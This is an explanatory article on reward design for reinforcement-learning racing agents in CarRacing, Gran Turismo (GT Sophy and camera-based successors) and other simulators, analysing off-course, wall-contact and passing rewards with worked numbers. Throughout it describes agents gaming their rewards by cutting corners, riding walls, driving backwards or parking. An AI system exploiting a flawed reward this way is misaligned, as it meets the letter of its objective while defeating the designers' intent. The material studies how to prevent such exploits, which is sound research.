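CarRacing avoids some of these problems because its reward doesn't depend directly on speed. The code for an older version of Gymnasium's environment subtracts 0.1 points per frame and adds 1,000/N points for each new tile, where N is the number of tiles on the track. Gymnasium's current documentation lists a limit of 1,000 steps per episode and a target score of 900, which is the score a car earns if it visits every tile and uses all 1,000 steps.

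On a track with 300 tiles, each new tile earns 3.33 points and each frame deducts 0.1, so one tile offsets about 33 frames. A car that visits every tile in 800 frames scores 1,000 − 80 = 920 points. Old tiles earn nothing and the frame penalty continues, so an agent can't gain reward by driving back and forth over them.

Skipping tiles usually loses more points than it saves too, so a competent driver has a strong incentive to visit every tile. At 800 frames a lap, the car spends about 2.7 frames on each tile. If it cuts across the grass and misses ten tiles, it loses 33.3 points. Even if the crossing took no time, it would save only 27 frames, worth 2.7 points.

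The time limit changes this for a slower car. Suppose it needs four frames per tile, so it reaches only 250 tiles before time runs out and scores 733 points. A hairpin of ten tiles takes it 80 frames, while crossing the grass takes 20. The shortcut saves 60 frames, enough to reach 15 more tiles further on. After subtracting the ten it missed, the car gains five tiles, or 16.7 points, but only because it is too slow to finish.

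To remove that gain, a designer would have to deduct more than 0.83 points for each of the 20 frames on the grass, over eight times the ordinary per-frame penalty. With a smaller deduction, driving across the grass would still score higher. If the program counts a tile as visited when a single wheel touches it, a car can also put some of its wheels on the grass without skipping any tiles.

The reward lost by missing a tile also depends on how the program defines a complete lap. If the car has to visit all 300 tiles, then after missing one on an 800-frame lap it may have to drive another 200 frames, losing 20 points in addition to the 3.33. If 95% of the tiles are enough, it can miss 15 and still finish, losing 50 points. This tolerance keeps one missed tile from ruining a good driver's lap, but it also reduces the penalty for each tile missed.

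Ending episodes early can also reward a car for stopping. A car that stands still from frame 200 to the time limit loses 80 points. If the designer ends the episode as soon as the car stops finding new tiles, the car avoids that loss, which equals the reward for 24 tiles. An agent that expects to find fewer than 24 more tiles would then do better to stop, much as the cars on the Corkscrew did. For the same reason, the penalty for driving off the playfield should be at least 100 points, the total frame penalty for a full episode. Otherwise a car that finds few tiles could gain by leaving early.

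The tile reward doesn't depend on direction, so a car that turns round at the start and drives the whole lap the wrong way visits the same tiles and earns the same points. This matters little with only one car on the track.

### Two cars and the same tiles

Direction starts to matter when there is a second car. *Deep Latent Competition* (Schwarting, Seyde and colleagues, 2021) extended CarRacing to several cars. Each car still loses 0.1 points per step, but the first car to reach a tile earns 1,000/N points and the second earns 500/N. Each car can earn the reward for a given tile only once, according to the software's documentation, *MultiCarRacing-v0*.

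If one car leads for the whole lap and both finish, the leader earns 1,000 points and the follower 500, before the time penalty. If the follower instead turns around at the start, and the cars are equally fast and pass each other safely, each reaches half the tiles first and the other half second, and earns 750 points. An agent that would otherwise trail for the whole lap therefore gains 250 points by driving the wrong way.

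Corner-cutting also becomes more attractive. On a 300-tile track, a follower that skips ten tiles to pass the leader loses ten second-place rewards of 1.67 points each. Once in front, it earns an extra 1.67 points per tile, so it recovers the loss after ten more tiles. Schwarting and colleagues state that the car has less grip off the road, which makes such a move harder, but the reward they describe includes no penalty for it.

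It also doesn't include one for driving backwards. The software's "backwards_flag" setting suggests that its developers had considered cars facing the wrong way, but the name alone doesn't show whether the setting affects the reward. The researchers measured win rates and scores over 100 races per pairing, repeated with five random seeds. After 500 training races, the agents that could predict how the two cars affect each other won 70% to 80% of their races against agents that could not. These win rates would count a car that won by cutting across the grass the same as one that stayed on the road.

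## Why does a progress reward pay for cutting corners, and how was this penalised in Gran Turismo?

In CarRacing, a car that cuts across the grass misses the tiles on the road it skipped and loses their reward. A progress reward has no such safeguard, because it depends only on how far the car's projected position has moved along the centreline, not on the ground the car drove over.

Within the track limits, the progress reward works as intended, because at the same speed a shorter path gets the car round a bend sooner. On a bend whose centreline has a radius of 50 metres, a car driving 5 metres inside the centreline covers 45 metres for every 50 metres of progress, so it earns 11% more reward per metre driven. But the formula doesn't account for the track edge, so a car 20 metres inside the centreline, well out on the grass, drives only 30 metres for the same progress and earns 67% more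 per metre.

Chicanes are especially easy to exploit. A chicane is a tight sequence of bends in alternating directions, usually built to slow cars down. If a car drives straight across the inside, its position projected onto the centreline still passes through every bend. When it rejoins the road, it has earned reward for the chicane's full centreline length.

A hairpin can produce an even larger error because the road doubles back alongside itself. A car crossing the grass between the two stretches reaches a point where the returning stretch is nearer. Its projected position then jumps to that stretch, and the car can gain hundreds of metres of progress in a single decision.

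### A chicane with invented numbers

In an invented example, a chicane measures 120 metres along the centreline. One car drives it legally at an average of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and takes 4 seconds. Another cuts straight across, covering 80 metres at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) in 1.6 seconds, and then continues along the road at the same speed.

A fair comparison covers the same 4 seconds for both cars, with one point per metre of progress.

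| Time | Legal line | Shortcut, plain progress reward | Shortcut, no progress reward off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1.6 seconds | 48 | 120 | 0 |
| Next 2.4 seconds | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 240 | 120 |

With the plain reward, the shortcut earns twice as much as the legal line. The last column shows the effect of masking, which here means setting the reward to zero whenever the car is off course. Masking removes the 120 points for the skipped road, but the car still saves 2.4 seconds, in which it earns another 120 points further on. Both cars end with the same reward, so masking alone gives the agent no reason to stay on the road.

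Whether a shortcut is worthwhile under masking depends on how much time it saves and how fast the car can go afterwards. If the chicane is D metres long, the legal line takes T seconds, the shortcut takes t seconds and the car then drives at speed v, cutting earns more when

v(T − t) > D

In the example, both sides equal 120. If the car could reach 300 km/h after the chicane, the 2.4 seconds would be worth 200 points, and taking the shortcut would be worthwhile. Masking is therefore weakest where a slow chicane leads to a fast straight.

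Discounting changes the result slightly. With GT Sophy's discount factor, the legal car's 120 points are worth about 99 at the start of the chicane, and the corner-cutting car's are worth about 90 because they arrive later. But the corner-cutting car is already doing 50 metres per second, while the legal car still has to accelerate. If reaching that speed takes another 4 seconds at a steady rate, the legal car loses 40 metres, worth about 23 points after discounting. The shortcut is then worth about 15 points more than the legal route, even with masking.

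The program must also never credit the skipped distance, even after the car rejoins the road. If it measured the next gain from the car's last position on the road, the car would collect all 120 points on rejoining. GT Sophy's reward compares only consecutive observations, so a returning car could earn credit for at most the progress it made between two decisions.

A penalty therefore has to make the shortcut worse than the legal line. Gran Turismo has its own penalties for this, but they come too late for the agent to learn much from them. A car serves its penalty by slowing down in a later zone of the track, and GT Sophy's discount factor reduces a loss 30 seconds away to about 4% of its value, so the agent needs to lose reward at the moment it leaves the road.

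### What GT Sophy lost by leaving the course

Wurman and colleagues used both measures. They masked progress whenever the car was off course, in their words "to reduce the incentive to cut corners", and added an off-course penalty. On the Seaside and Maggiore tracks, the penalty at each decision was

−(time spent off course since the last decision) × (speed in km/h)²

The timer runs only while the game classifies the car as off course, which requires at least three tyres out of bounds. A car can therefore keep two tyres over the limit through a whole bend and still earn its normal progress reward without a penalty. Once a third tyre crosses, the agent loses all progress reward for that decision and receives the full penalty for its speed, whether the car is a few centimetres or ten metres outside the limit.

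The shortcut in the example lasts 1.6 seconds at 180 km/h, so its penalty before weighting is 1.6 × 180² = 51,840. For the Circuit de la Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues used speed instead of squared speed, which gives 1.6 × 180 = 288. They doubled this speed-based penalty in the track's first and final chicanes, where the same shortcut would give 576.

Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the Sarthe penalty is the same for every metre driven off course. The squared version penalises each metre more at higher speed. For the same 80 metres of grass at three speeds, the rules give the following totals, again before weighting.

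| Speed across the grass | Time off course | Time × speed | Time × speed² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 3.2 s | 288 | 25,920 |
| 180 km/h | 1.6 s | 288 | 51,840 |
| 324 km/h | 0.89 s | 288 | 93,312 |

If the penalty depended only on time spent off the course, the fastest crossing would receive the smallest penalty. Basing it on distance removes that advantage. Squaring the speed makes the penalty largest for the fastest crossing, which usually saves the most time. Wurman and colleagues say they squared the speed to further discourage shortcuts that could gain a car a lot of ground.

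Each raw total is multiplied by a penalty weight before it enters the reward, so the totals alone do not show how severe the penalties were. Wurman and colleagues set these weights separately for each track. In the example, taking 100 points from the car that cuts would require a weight of about 0.002 with the squared formula and about 0.35 with the linear one. Switching formulas without changing the weight would change the penalty by a factor of 180 at this speed. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the whole eight-component reward as the product of years of repeated design and experiment.

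Squaring the speed also made learning harder. At 300 km/h, one decision step off course produces a raw penalty of 9,000, compared with about 8 metres of progress for a step on the road. The critic must therefore assign very different values to two cars in almost the same place, one with two tyres out of bounds and one with three. Wurman and colleagues report that the large penalties made the critic's training unstable.

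They responded by limiting how much a single batch of experience could change the critic. Training computes a gradient, a list of adjustments to the network's parameters. Whenever the gradient's overall magnitude exceeded 10, the program scaled it down to 10. This technique, called gradient clipping, doesn't change the penalty, so the critic can still learn the penalty's full size, but over more steps.

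Wurman and colleagues also changed the formula at Sarthe, where their car could exceed 300 km/h and where they describe the corners as particularly easy to cut. They chose the linear version to keep the values from exploding. This weakened the extra deterrent against fast shortcuts on the track that arguably needed it most, but they made up for some of the loss by doubling the penalty in the two difficult chicanes. They also masked the passing bonus in those chicanes and gave the agent extra practice at the final one in light traffic. GT Sophy still received small penalties for exceeding the track limits in the October 2021 races.

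Progress and time off course both depend on the interval between two observations. A network delay lengthens that interval, so a single decision can seem to produce unusually high progress or an unusually heavy penalty. Wurman and colleagues removed the affected data from training to keep these errors out of the critic's estimates.

### The agent that got slower without the penalty

Wurman and colleagues tested the off-course penalty on the Maggiore track by training five agents with it and five without. The agents trained with the penalty averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps. Those trained without it were slower, averaging 115.07 seconds, and stayed within the limits on 90% of laps.

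As expected, the agent drove fewer legal laps without the penalty, but nine in ten were still legal. Masking may explain much of this, since it is part of the progress reward and presumably stayed in place when the researchers removed the penalty. The loss of grip on grass would also discourage the agent from leaving the road. No published run removes both the mask and the penalty, so nobody has measured how often GT Sophy would cut corners under a plain progress reward.

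The slower lap time is harder to explain. Removing the penalty cannot make the fastest possible lap slower, because an agent without it could still drive every lap that the other agents drove. Either the agents trained without the penalty failed to find that lap, or their reward favoured a different one. Wurman and colleagues do not explain the result.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the agents without the penalty were slow. The researchers also trained GT Sophy on Maggiore from 15 different random starting points, and every run eventually beat the best human time, although the slowest needed 25 days. Valerio Gallo, one of the world's top players, set a best lap of 114.466 seconds in the July 2021 time trial. The agents without the penalty were on average about 0.6 seconds slower than that, which would be a poor result even for a single standard run.

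A more likely explanation is that the penalty gives the agent earlier feedback. When a car runs wide on to the grass, the mistake slows it over the next few seconds through lost grip and a slower exit. Without the penalty, the critic has to link that loss to a decision that may have been 20 or 30 steps earlier. With the penalty, the agent loses reward within a tenth of a second. Wurman and colleagues make a similar point about their reward in general, saying that it let the agent learn quickly from staying on the track and driving fast.

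The penalty may also have made the agent's training more useful. Without it, an agent probably spends more of its training on grass and run-off areas and less on refining the fast line on the road. The extra illegal laps did not necessarily involve shortcuts, because the game also counts a car as off course when it slides too wide on the way out of a bend. An agent that makes this mistake more often will be slower and have more illegal laps.

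An added penalty also made agents faster in another simulator. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained agents at the Toyota Research Institute to drive a simulated Lexus racing car around Fuji Speedway. In one version, they subtracted reward whenever the car strayed from a professional driver's average path. This could only lower the reward for a given lap, yet the average lap time across four training runs fell from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds. They concluded that the human driver's line was slightly better than the one the agent had found on its own, and that the extra term could help an agent learn.

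That result makes the feedback explanation for Maggiore more plausible but does not prove it, because the Toyota penalty contained information about a good racing line, while GT Sophy's penalty marked only where the car was not allowed to go.

At Sarthe, removing the penalty made the agent faster, but it would have received 28 seconds of race penalties, about a seventh of GT Sophy's 193-second time-trial lap. The evidence is weaker than for Maggiore because Sony AI presents it as a chart for one car and doesn't give the number of training runs. The difference between the tracks still makes sense, because an illegal line can save a lot of time on a track with high speeds and corners that are easy to cut. Where leaving the road saves little time, an agent without the penalty may just drive less precisely.

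Even with the penalty, about one lap in 50 on Maggiore broke the limits. For the races against human players, Wurman and colleagues therefore also selected from thousands of policies saved during training. They first narrowed these down by comparing lap times with measures of collisions and time off course. People then reviewed the remaining candidates and raced against some of them, so the final agent's good behaviour partly reflects this selection.

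### A simpler penalty for agents that drive by camera

Sony AI's later agents see the road through a camera image instead of receiving a map of its edges. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* describes the first of them, which drove alone in time trials in Gran Turismo 7. It kept the three-tyre rule but used the linear form of the penalty on all its tracks:

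−10 × (time off course since the last decision) × (speed)

The description calls this a "shortcut penalty" and says it is meant to stop the agent from breaking the rules by cutting corners. It does not mention masking progress off course. The weight of 10 was chosen by trial, and the paper gives no unit for speed. If speed is in metres per second, the agent loses 10 points for every metre it drives off course and gains 1 point for every metre of progress.

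In the invented chicane, the car would then lose 800 points for driving over 80 metres of grass. Even if it kept its progress for the skipped road, it would finish the 4 seconds with 240 − 800 = −560 points, against 120 for the legal line. With a penalty this high, the agent has no incentive to cut an ordinary chicane, and masking makes little difference.

Masking could still matter at a long hairpin. Suppose two stretches of road run 40 metres apart, and cutting across the grass between them skips 600 metres of road. A legal car drives those 600 metres in 12 seconds. Another car crosses the grass in 1.6 seconds at 25 metres per second, then continues at 50 metres per second. The totals over the same 12 seconds are as follows.

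| Source of reward | Legal line | Shortcut, progress counted | Shortcut, progress masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress between the two points | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Progress after rejoining | 0 | 520 | 520 |
| Off-course penalty | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| Total | 600 | 720 | 120 |

Without masking, the shortcut earns more reward than the legal line despite the heavy penalty, because the penalty depends on the 40 metres of grass while the reward depends on the 600 metres of road. Masking reverses this result, as would raising the weight above 13, since the penalty would then exceed 520 points. This weakness in the published formula is hypothetical and would require a track with no barrier or deep gravel between the two stretches. The research on these agents does not report any car using such a shortcut.

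The camera agent learned to drive very close to the track limits. In one chicane at Monza, it took a line nearer the edge than the fastest human player's, lost only about a sixth as much speed and gained 0.24 seconds. One would expect this kind of line from a reward that applies no penalty until the third tyre goes out of bounds. The evaluation reports lap times but not how many laps stayed within bounds, so it doesn't measure how well the penalty worked.

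The researchers also had the agent practise returning to the track. Some training episodes began with the car off the track by up to 5% of the track's width, pointing towards a spot on the centreline 30 metres ahead.

For comparison, the researchers trained a version of GT Sophy that kept its map of the track edges, using the same tracks and reward. Its lap times were similar to the camera agent's, so the linear penalty was compatible with record-breaking laps whether the agent saw the edges in an image or received their coordinates. But no run removed the penalty or replaced it with the squared version, so the study cannot show which formula is better.

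Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, used the same penalty in races against 19 computer-controlled cars. They kept the three-tyre rule and the weight of 10, and again described no masking. Their tests included Sarthe, where the cars reached 340 km/h, and they listed no extra penalty for its chicanes.

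Racing in traffic makes a shortcut more valuable. In addition to the progress reward, their agent earned 3 points for every metre it gained on each nearby opponent, so cutting past several cars at once could offset more of the penalty. They note that the wide run-off areas at Spa allowed the agent to exploit the kerbs and improve its racing line. They chose the final policies based on the agent's winning margin and the time it spent in contact with other cars. They reported no figures for time off course, so the results show that an agent trained with this penalty can win, but not how often it broke the track limits when it won.

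### A track edge drawn partly from human laps

Agents in Gran Turismo are held to the game's own definition of off course. Subosits and colleagues had to define their own limit to compare their agent fairly with a professional driver. Their basic rule, that all four tyres must stay inside the white lines, was stricter than the game's. They then widened the track wherever the driver had used extra space in the recorded laps.

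The agent earned progress only while the car was on this racing surface. Outside it, the penalty depended on squared speed and on the car's position across the track, measured on the same scale as in TORCS, with ±1 at the edges. Their printed formula is

q × (position across the track) × (speed)²

with a weight q of 1. As printed, it would give a positive reward on one side of the track, so it is presumably shorthand for a deduction based on the size of the position, whichever side the car is on.

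Unlike the three-tyre rule, this penalty grows as the car moves further out, so a car that has strayed loses less as it moves back towards the road. The penalty still starts abruptly at the edge. If speed is in metres per second and the penalty applies at every decision, a car travelling at 50 metres per second loses 2,500 points per decision just outside the limit and 3,000 when it is 20% further from the middle. On the road, the same car earns about 5 points per decision.

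The agents' average total reward was about 6,900 points, so one decision off course at that speed could remove more than a third of it. The average totals differed by only about 7 points across the four training runs, which suggests the trained agents rarely or never crossed the limit during testing. Subosits and colleagues also ended a training episode early and added a further penalty if the car went too far off the track. Their rule is close to a ban in practice, whereas GT Sophy's penalty worked only if its designers set it high enough.

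Drawing the track edge from human laps gives the agent and the driver the same limits. If the driver regularly uses a strip of tarmac beyond the white line, the agent can use it too. With the standard car, the agent's best lap was 96.63 seconds and the driver's was 98.38. Because they shared the same limits, the agent's faster time is unlikely to have come from a wider track.

The method also makes the driver's habits part of the rules. If the driver ran wide in one bend, even by mistake, the extra space could become legal for the agent on every lap. Where the driver stayed inside the white line, the agent had to stay there too, even if race officials would have allowed more room. The driver's laps set only the outer boundary, so the agent could still take a different line within it. It drove closer to the inside edge than the driver did, which shortened its path but lowered its minimum speed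 in the corners.

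## Why do agents ride along walls, and which wall penalties worked?

An off-course penalty doesn't stop a car from riding along a barrier at the edge of the track, because the barrier keeps the car's tyres in bounds. The car also still earns its progress reward. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty for touching the wall, the agent loses only the speed that the simulator takes away on contact.

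### How a barrier turns a car

To follow a bend of radius r at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Normally the tyres supply all of it. If they can supply 12 metres per second squared, about 1.2 times gravity, the car can take a 50-metre-radius bend at no more than about 88 km/h, so a driver who arrives at 144 km/h (40 metres per second) has to brake.

At that speed, the bend requires an inward acceleration of 32 metres per second squared. A barrier around the outside can supply the missing 20 by pushing the car inwards, but the bodywork scrapes along it, which slows the car. If the coefficient of friction between the car and the barrier is 0.3, the car loses 6 metres per second every second, half as much as under hard braking. With a coefficient of 1, it would lose 20, which is more than under hard braking.

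The angle of impact also affects how much speed a car keeps. If it doesn't bounce, a car that hits the wall at 20 degrees keeps 94% of its speed along the wall, while one that hits at 60 degrees keeps half. Wall-riding therefore works best with a shallow impact, a slippery barrier and little or no damage, and a game can easily provide all three.

Wall-riding has also worked with a real car. Near the end of a 2022 playoff race at Martinsville in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, Ross Chastain drove into the wall at Turn 3. According to NBC Sports' *NASCAR outlaws Ross Chastain Martinsville move*, he rode it around the track faster than the rest of the field and passed five cars. The Drive reports that officials first said the pass was within the rules. But in January 2023, NASCAR (2023) announced time penalties for similar moves under existing rules. Chapman (2024) reports in *NASCAR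 ‘could not tolerate’ wall ride repeat* that officials penalised Christopher Bell for a similar move at the same track in November 2024.

Chastain rode the wall near the end of the race, so any speed he lost afterwards hardly mattered. A learning agent with a short time horizon has a similar incentive at every bend, because it gives little weight to what happens a few seconds later.

### Guard rails in a rally game

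Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, encountered wall-riding in the rally game World Rally Championship 6. They began with a reward based on the car's speed and its angle to the road, which Mnih and colleagues had used in TORCS. In their tests, this reward did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. They point out that the rail follows the road, so a car pressed against it points the right way and loses no reward for its angle.

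The agent's horizon was also short. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of reward functions for driving, reports that the agent had a discount factor of 0.99 and a time step of 33 milliseconds. Its effective horizon was therefore about 3.3 seconds, or less than 100 metres of road at the speeds these cars reached.

Jaritz and colleagues added a penalty for the distance d from the middle of the road:

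v(cos α − d)

where v is the speed and α is the angle between the car and the road. They then compared the two rewards on a single track, using the same network for both.

| Reward | Hits per kilometre | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and angle | 9.2 | 106.3 km/h |
| Speed, angle and distance from the middle | 2.3 | 91.4 km/h |

The distance term removed three-quarters of the hits but made the car 14% slower, which adds about 5.5 seconds per kilometre. This comparison is measured, so it is stronger evidence than the remark about sliding. But the hit count covers collisions with any object, including obstacles, and does not measure how long a car stays against a rail, so it is only indirect evidence that the agent stopped riding the rails.

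Part of the lost speed may come from the distance term, which penalises a car for using the width of the road. Jaritz and colleagues observed that their agent always tried to stay in the centre and did not take turns on the inside. They also tried penalising distance only beyond the edge of the road, which can deter a car from scraping a rail only if the rail stands outside that edge. This version still reduced hits considerably, but by less than their other two distance rewards. They suspect it was harder to learn from because the penalty does not change while the car is on the road.

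The distance term did not eliminate collisions on harder roads. After training on three tracks totalling 29.6 kilometres, the agent averaged 73 km/h and still hit something 5.44 times per kilometre. The number of hits fell during training even though the reward did not penalise them, which the researchers attribute to the speed lost in each collision. They add that even the best human players collide with the scenery in this game.

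### Agents that would not brake

In Gran Turismo Sport, Fuchs and colleagues penalised contact with the wall instead of the car's position on the road. They attribute wall-riding to the agent's short-term bias, which reduces its incentive to brake.

Suppose one car brakes for a bend and another hits the wall. After one second, the braking car has lost 20 metres to the other, but by five seconds its better exit has gained it 40 metres. The braking car ends up 20 metres ahead, but an agent making ten decisions a second compares the loss discounted over 10 steps with the gain discounted over 50.

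| Discount factor | Loss from braking | Gain from the better exit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (their Mazda) | 16.3 | 14.6 | Hit the wall |
| 0.982 (their Audi) | 16.7 | 16.1 | Hit the wall |
| 0.9896 (GT Sophy) | 18.0 | 23.7 | Brake |

A higher discount factor would reduce this bias, but it would also make the total reward vary more and be harder to trace to particular actions. Fuchs and colleagues kept the lower discount factor and added a wall penalty to counteract the bias. Without that penalty, they write, their agents "did not brake and simply grinded along the track's walls in sharp curves".

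The first penalty tried was a fixed one for wall contact. Depending on the penalty's size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of touching a wall.

Both outcomes make sense. A car at 180 km/h gains 5 metres per decision, worth 5 points. If it loses 1 point for each decision in contact with the wall, it still earns 4, so the penalty may be too small to make it brake. A much larger penalty creates a different problem early in training, when the agent can't yet steer well. If it touches the wall in one decision out of five, it earns 25 points of progress for each contact, so any penalty above 25 makes driving worse than parking. A parked car gets no practice at bends, much like the cars that stopped on the Corkscrew track in TORCS.

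A fixed penalty applied at every decision also favours speed, the same flaw as in an off-course penalty based only on time. A car scraping along 50 metres of barrier is penalised ten times at 180 km/h but twenty times at 90 km/h.

### A penalty that grows with speed

The version that worked is proportional to the square of the car's speed. The reward at each decision is

progress − 0.0005 × (speed)² if the car is touching a wall

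and progress alone if it isn't. Fuchs and colleagues describe this as scaling the penalty with kinetic energy, which is also proportional to squared speed, and justify it by the energy-dependent loss that a car suffers when it hits a wall.

Neither the main text nor the appendix states the units of progress or speed, so the strength of the penalty is uncertain. If progress is in metres, as it was for GT Sophy, the penalty's strength still depends heavily on which of the two likely units is used for speed.

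| Speed | Progress per decision | Penalty, speed in metres per second | Penalty, speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 180 km/h | 5 | 1.25 | 16.2 |

For a car scraping along a wall at 180 km/h, the penalty is only a quarter of the progress reward if speed is in metres per second, but more than three times the reward if speed is in km/h.

Even the weaker version of the penalty could be enough. In the braking example with a discount factor of 0.98, hitting the wall was better than braking by only 1.8 points. If the car were in contact with the wall at 180 km/h for two decisions, one second from now, the penalty would be about 2 points after discounting, so braking would be better. The penalty only has to exceed what the agent gains by hitting the wall instead of braking, which can be much smaller than the car's progress.

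Squaring the speed in the penalty also helps keep agents from standing still. Progress is proportional to speed and the penalty to its square, so a car that is slow enough always gains more reward than it loses, even in constant contact with a wall. The break-even point is about 56 km/h if speed is measured in km/h, but 720 km/h if it is measured in metres per second, which no car would reach. A clumsy agent therefore does better to creep around the track than to park, so it keeps getting practice. Slowing down before an impact also reduces the penalty straight away, even if the agent still hits the wall.

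This argument fits what Fuchs and colleagues saw, but they did not test it. They briefly describe agents grinding along walls, ignoring penalties and standing still, but give no lap times, contact counts or number of runs for any of the failed designs. Their account is first-hand evidence that these behaviours occurred, but it does not measure how each penalty affected them.

### Was riding the wall actually faster?

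The agents with the squared-speed penalty set faster laps than every human player in the comparison data. All times are in seconds.

| Car and track | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi TT Cup, first track | 75.913 | 76.062 | 82.300 | 52,303 |
| Mazda Demio, first track | 99.408 | 99.445 | 107.259 | 28,083 |
| Audi TT Cup, second track | 126.701 | 127.319 | 133.980 | 52,335 |

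A game update later changed the Audi's handling, so Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent for the new version on the first track. The agent lapped in 74.686 seconds, compared with 74.775 for the fastest of 71,005 players.

The agents had learned to brake. On the second track, the Audi began slowing about 100 metres before a hairpin. The agents also drove very close to the walls without pressing against them. An expert player who raced on two of the three car and track combinations said he could technically drive the same path, but would touch the wall and ruin his lap in 999 of 1,000 attempts. The game's built-in driver kept a safety margin from the walls, so it had to turn more tightly and left some bends up to 50 km/h slower than the agents.

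The main advantage of a contact penalty over a distance penalty is that an agent can pass a few centimetres from the barrier and still earn its full reward, so the penalty doesn't discourage a racing line that uses the whole road. The published lap times don't prove that the wall penalty made the agents fast, because they don't include any for an agent trained without it.

Other tests suggest that hitting walls lost time in this game. When the researchers delayed the trained agent's reactions by 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest bend on the first track, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds over the lap. When they increased the grip of its tyres, it briefly touched the inside edge in two bends and lost 0.1 seconds. These were accidents by an agent that had learned to avoid walls, and one that had practised using them might have lost less. The results still support the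 explanation that the earlier agents rode the walls because they undervalued the later loss, not because doing so was faster.

Another Sony team gave a different reason for using the same penalty. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) wrote that it prevents the agent from learning to save time by hitting a wall. A longer horizon might by itself remove much of the incentive if contact is slow, but it won't help if contact saves time, because even an agent rewarded purely for lap time would then use the wall. Imamura and colleagues do not describe an agent that gained time this way.

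Imamura and colleagues' own agent drove the Mazda on the same track but got information about the road from the game's screen, in images that reached it 67 milliseconds late. It still placed among the top 10% of about 28,000 players, and the researchers saw it pass very close to the inner wall in most corners.

### From squared speed to distance along the wall

GT Sophy kept the squared speed but multiplied it by the time the car had spent touching a wall since the last decision, which makes the penalty for brief contact more accurate. The game runs at 60 frames a second, and the agent makes a decision every six frames. A car that touches the wall for one frame at 180 km/h receives a raw penalty of 540, while one that scrapes along it for all six frames receives 3,240. If the program checked for contact only at each decision, the earlier formula would count the one-frame touch either in full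 or not at all.

Wurman and colleagues say only that the wall penalty is meant to help the agent learn to avoid walls. They kept it squared even on the fast Circuit de la Sarthe, where they made the off-course penalty linear. They attribute instability in the critic's training to the off-course penalty and the penalty for hitting another car from behind, but don't mention the wall penalty. The agent may have hit walls less often than it left the course, which could explain the difference, but they publish no figures for wall contact.

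The camera-based agent described in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* used plain speed instead of squared speed, with a weight of 10:

−10 × (time in contact with a wall since the last decision) × (speed)

The penalty's stated purpose is to stop the agent from exploiting walls to change direction quickly, which describes wall-riding. Lee and colleagues give the same reason for the penalty in their 2025 racing agent, which uses the same formula with a weight of 20.

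Like the linear off-course penalty, this wall penalty is proportional to the distance travelled. If speed is in metres per second, 50 metres of wall contact subtracts 500 points with the 2024 weight and 1,000 with the 2025 weight, at any speed. The agent gains only about 50 points of progress over the same distance.

The higher weight may be useful in traffic, where a wall ride can also earn the passing bonus of 3 points for every metre gained on each nearby opponent. If a car rode the wall for 50 metres and gained 20 metres on each of five opponents, as Chastain might have done, it would earn 300 points for passing and lose 1,000 for touching the wall. Even at the lower weight, it would lose more points than it gained. Lee and colleagues do not explain why they doubled the weight.

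The linear penalty has one disadvantage compared with the squared version. Slowing down does not reduce the penalty for scraping along a given length of wall, so a car in constant contact cannot earn a positive reward at any speed. With a weight of 10, an agent that touches walls over more than about a tenth of its distance would earn more reward by standing still, and with a weight of 20 the limit is about a twentieth. An untrained agent on a narrow track could easily exceed that. Neither team reports cars standing still, though, and both trained agents that were faster than leading human players on the Tokyo Expressway. Lee and colleagues describe that track as having tight boundaries and no run-off, so an agent there has little room to avoid the walls.

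The camera-based agent beat the fastest human time there in 99.8% of its test laps, but it is unclear how much the wall penalty contributed, because none of the ablations for GT Sophy and the two camera-based agents remove it. The race results reported for the 2025 agent include contact with other cars but not with barriers. The published work therefore doesn't show whether squared or plain speed works better in the penalty, or whether agents with GT Sophy's longer horizon would still ride the walls without one.

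## How were the rules on overtaking and contact turned into rewards?

Penalties for leaving the course and touching walls are enough for a car driving alone. When Wurman and colleagues added opponents, the progress reward gave GT Sophy too little incentive to overtake. If the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which broke no racing rule and earned plenty of progress reward without risking a serious collision.

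The incentive to overtake can be weak, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent is following another car, both average 50 metres per second, and the agent could drive 1% faster on a clear road. With GT Sophy's discount factor, the agent's future progress is worth about 480 points, so getting past the other car adds at most 5 points. A collision that stops the agent for five seconds loses it about 196 points. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a collision is below 2.4%.

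### A bonus for gaining ground

The remedy, which Wurman and colleagues took from earlier work on overtaking, was a passing bonus:

Σ (gap before − gap after)

The gap is how far an opponent is ahead of the agent along the centreline, and it is negative if the opponent is behind. The sum covers every opponent that was between 20 metres behind the agent and 40 metres ahead of it at either the previous decision or the current one.

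The agent earns 2 points before weighting for closing a gap from 12 metres to 10, and the same for extending a lead from 3 metres to 5. A complete pass, from one end of the window to the other, earns about 60 points. The agent gets no further bonus for pulling away past the end of the window, and only the progress reward encourages it to chase a car more than 40 metres ahead.

The bonus is symmetric, so the agent loses as much for dropping back as it earns for catching up. Wurman and colleagues give two reasons for this. The loss keeps the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly letting an opponent past and overtaking it again, and it encourages the agent to defend its position.

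The symmetry is between each agent's own gains and losses, not between the two cars in a duel. A chasing car starts earning the bonus 40 metres behind the car in front, which loses nothing until the chaser is within 20 metres.

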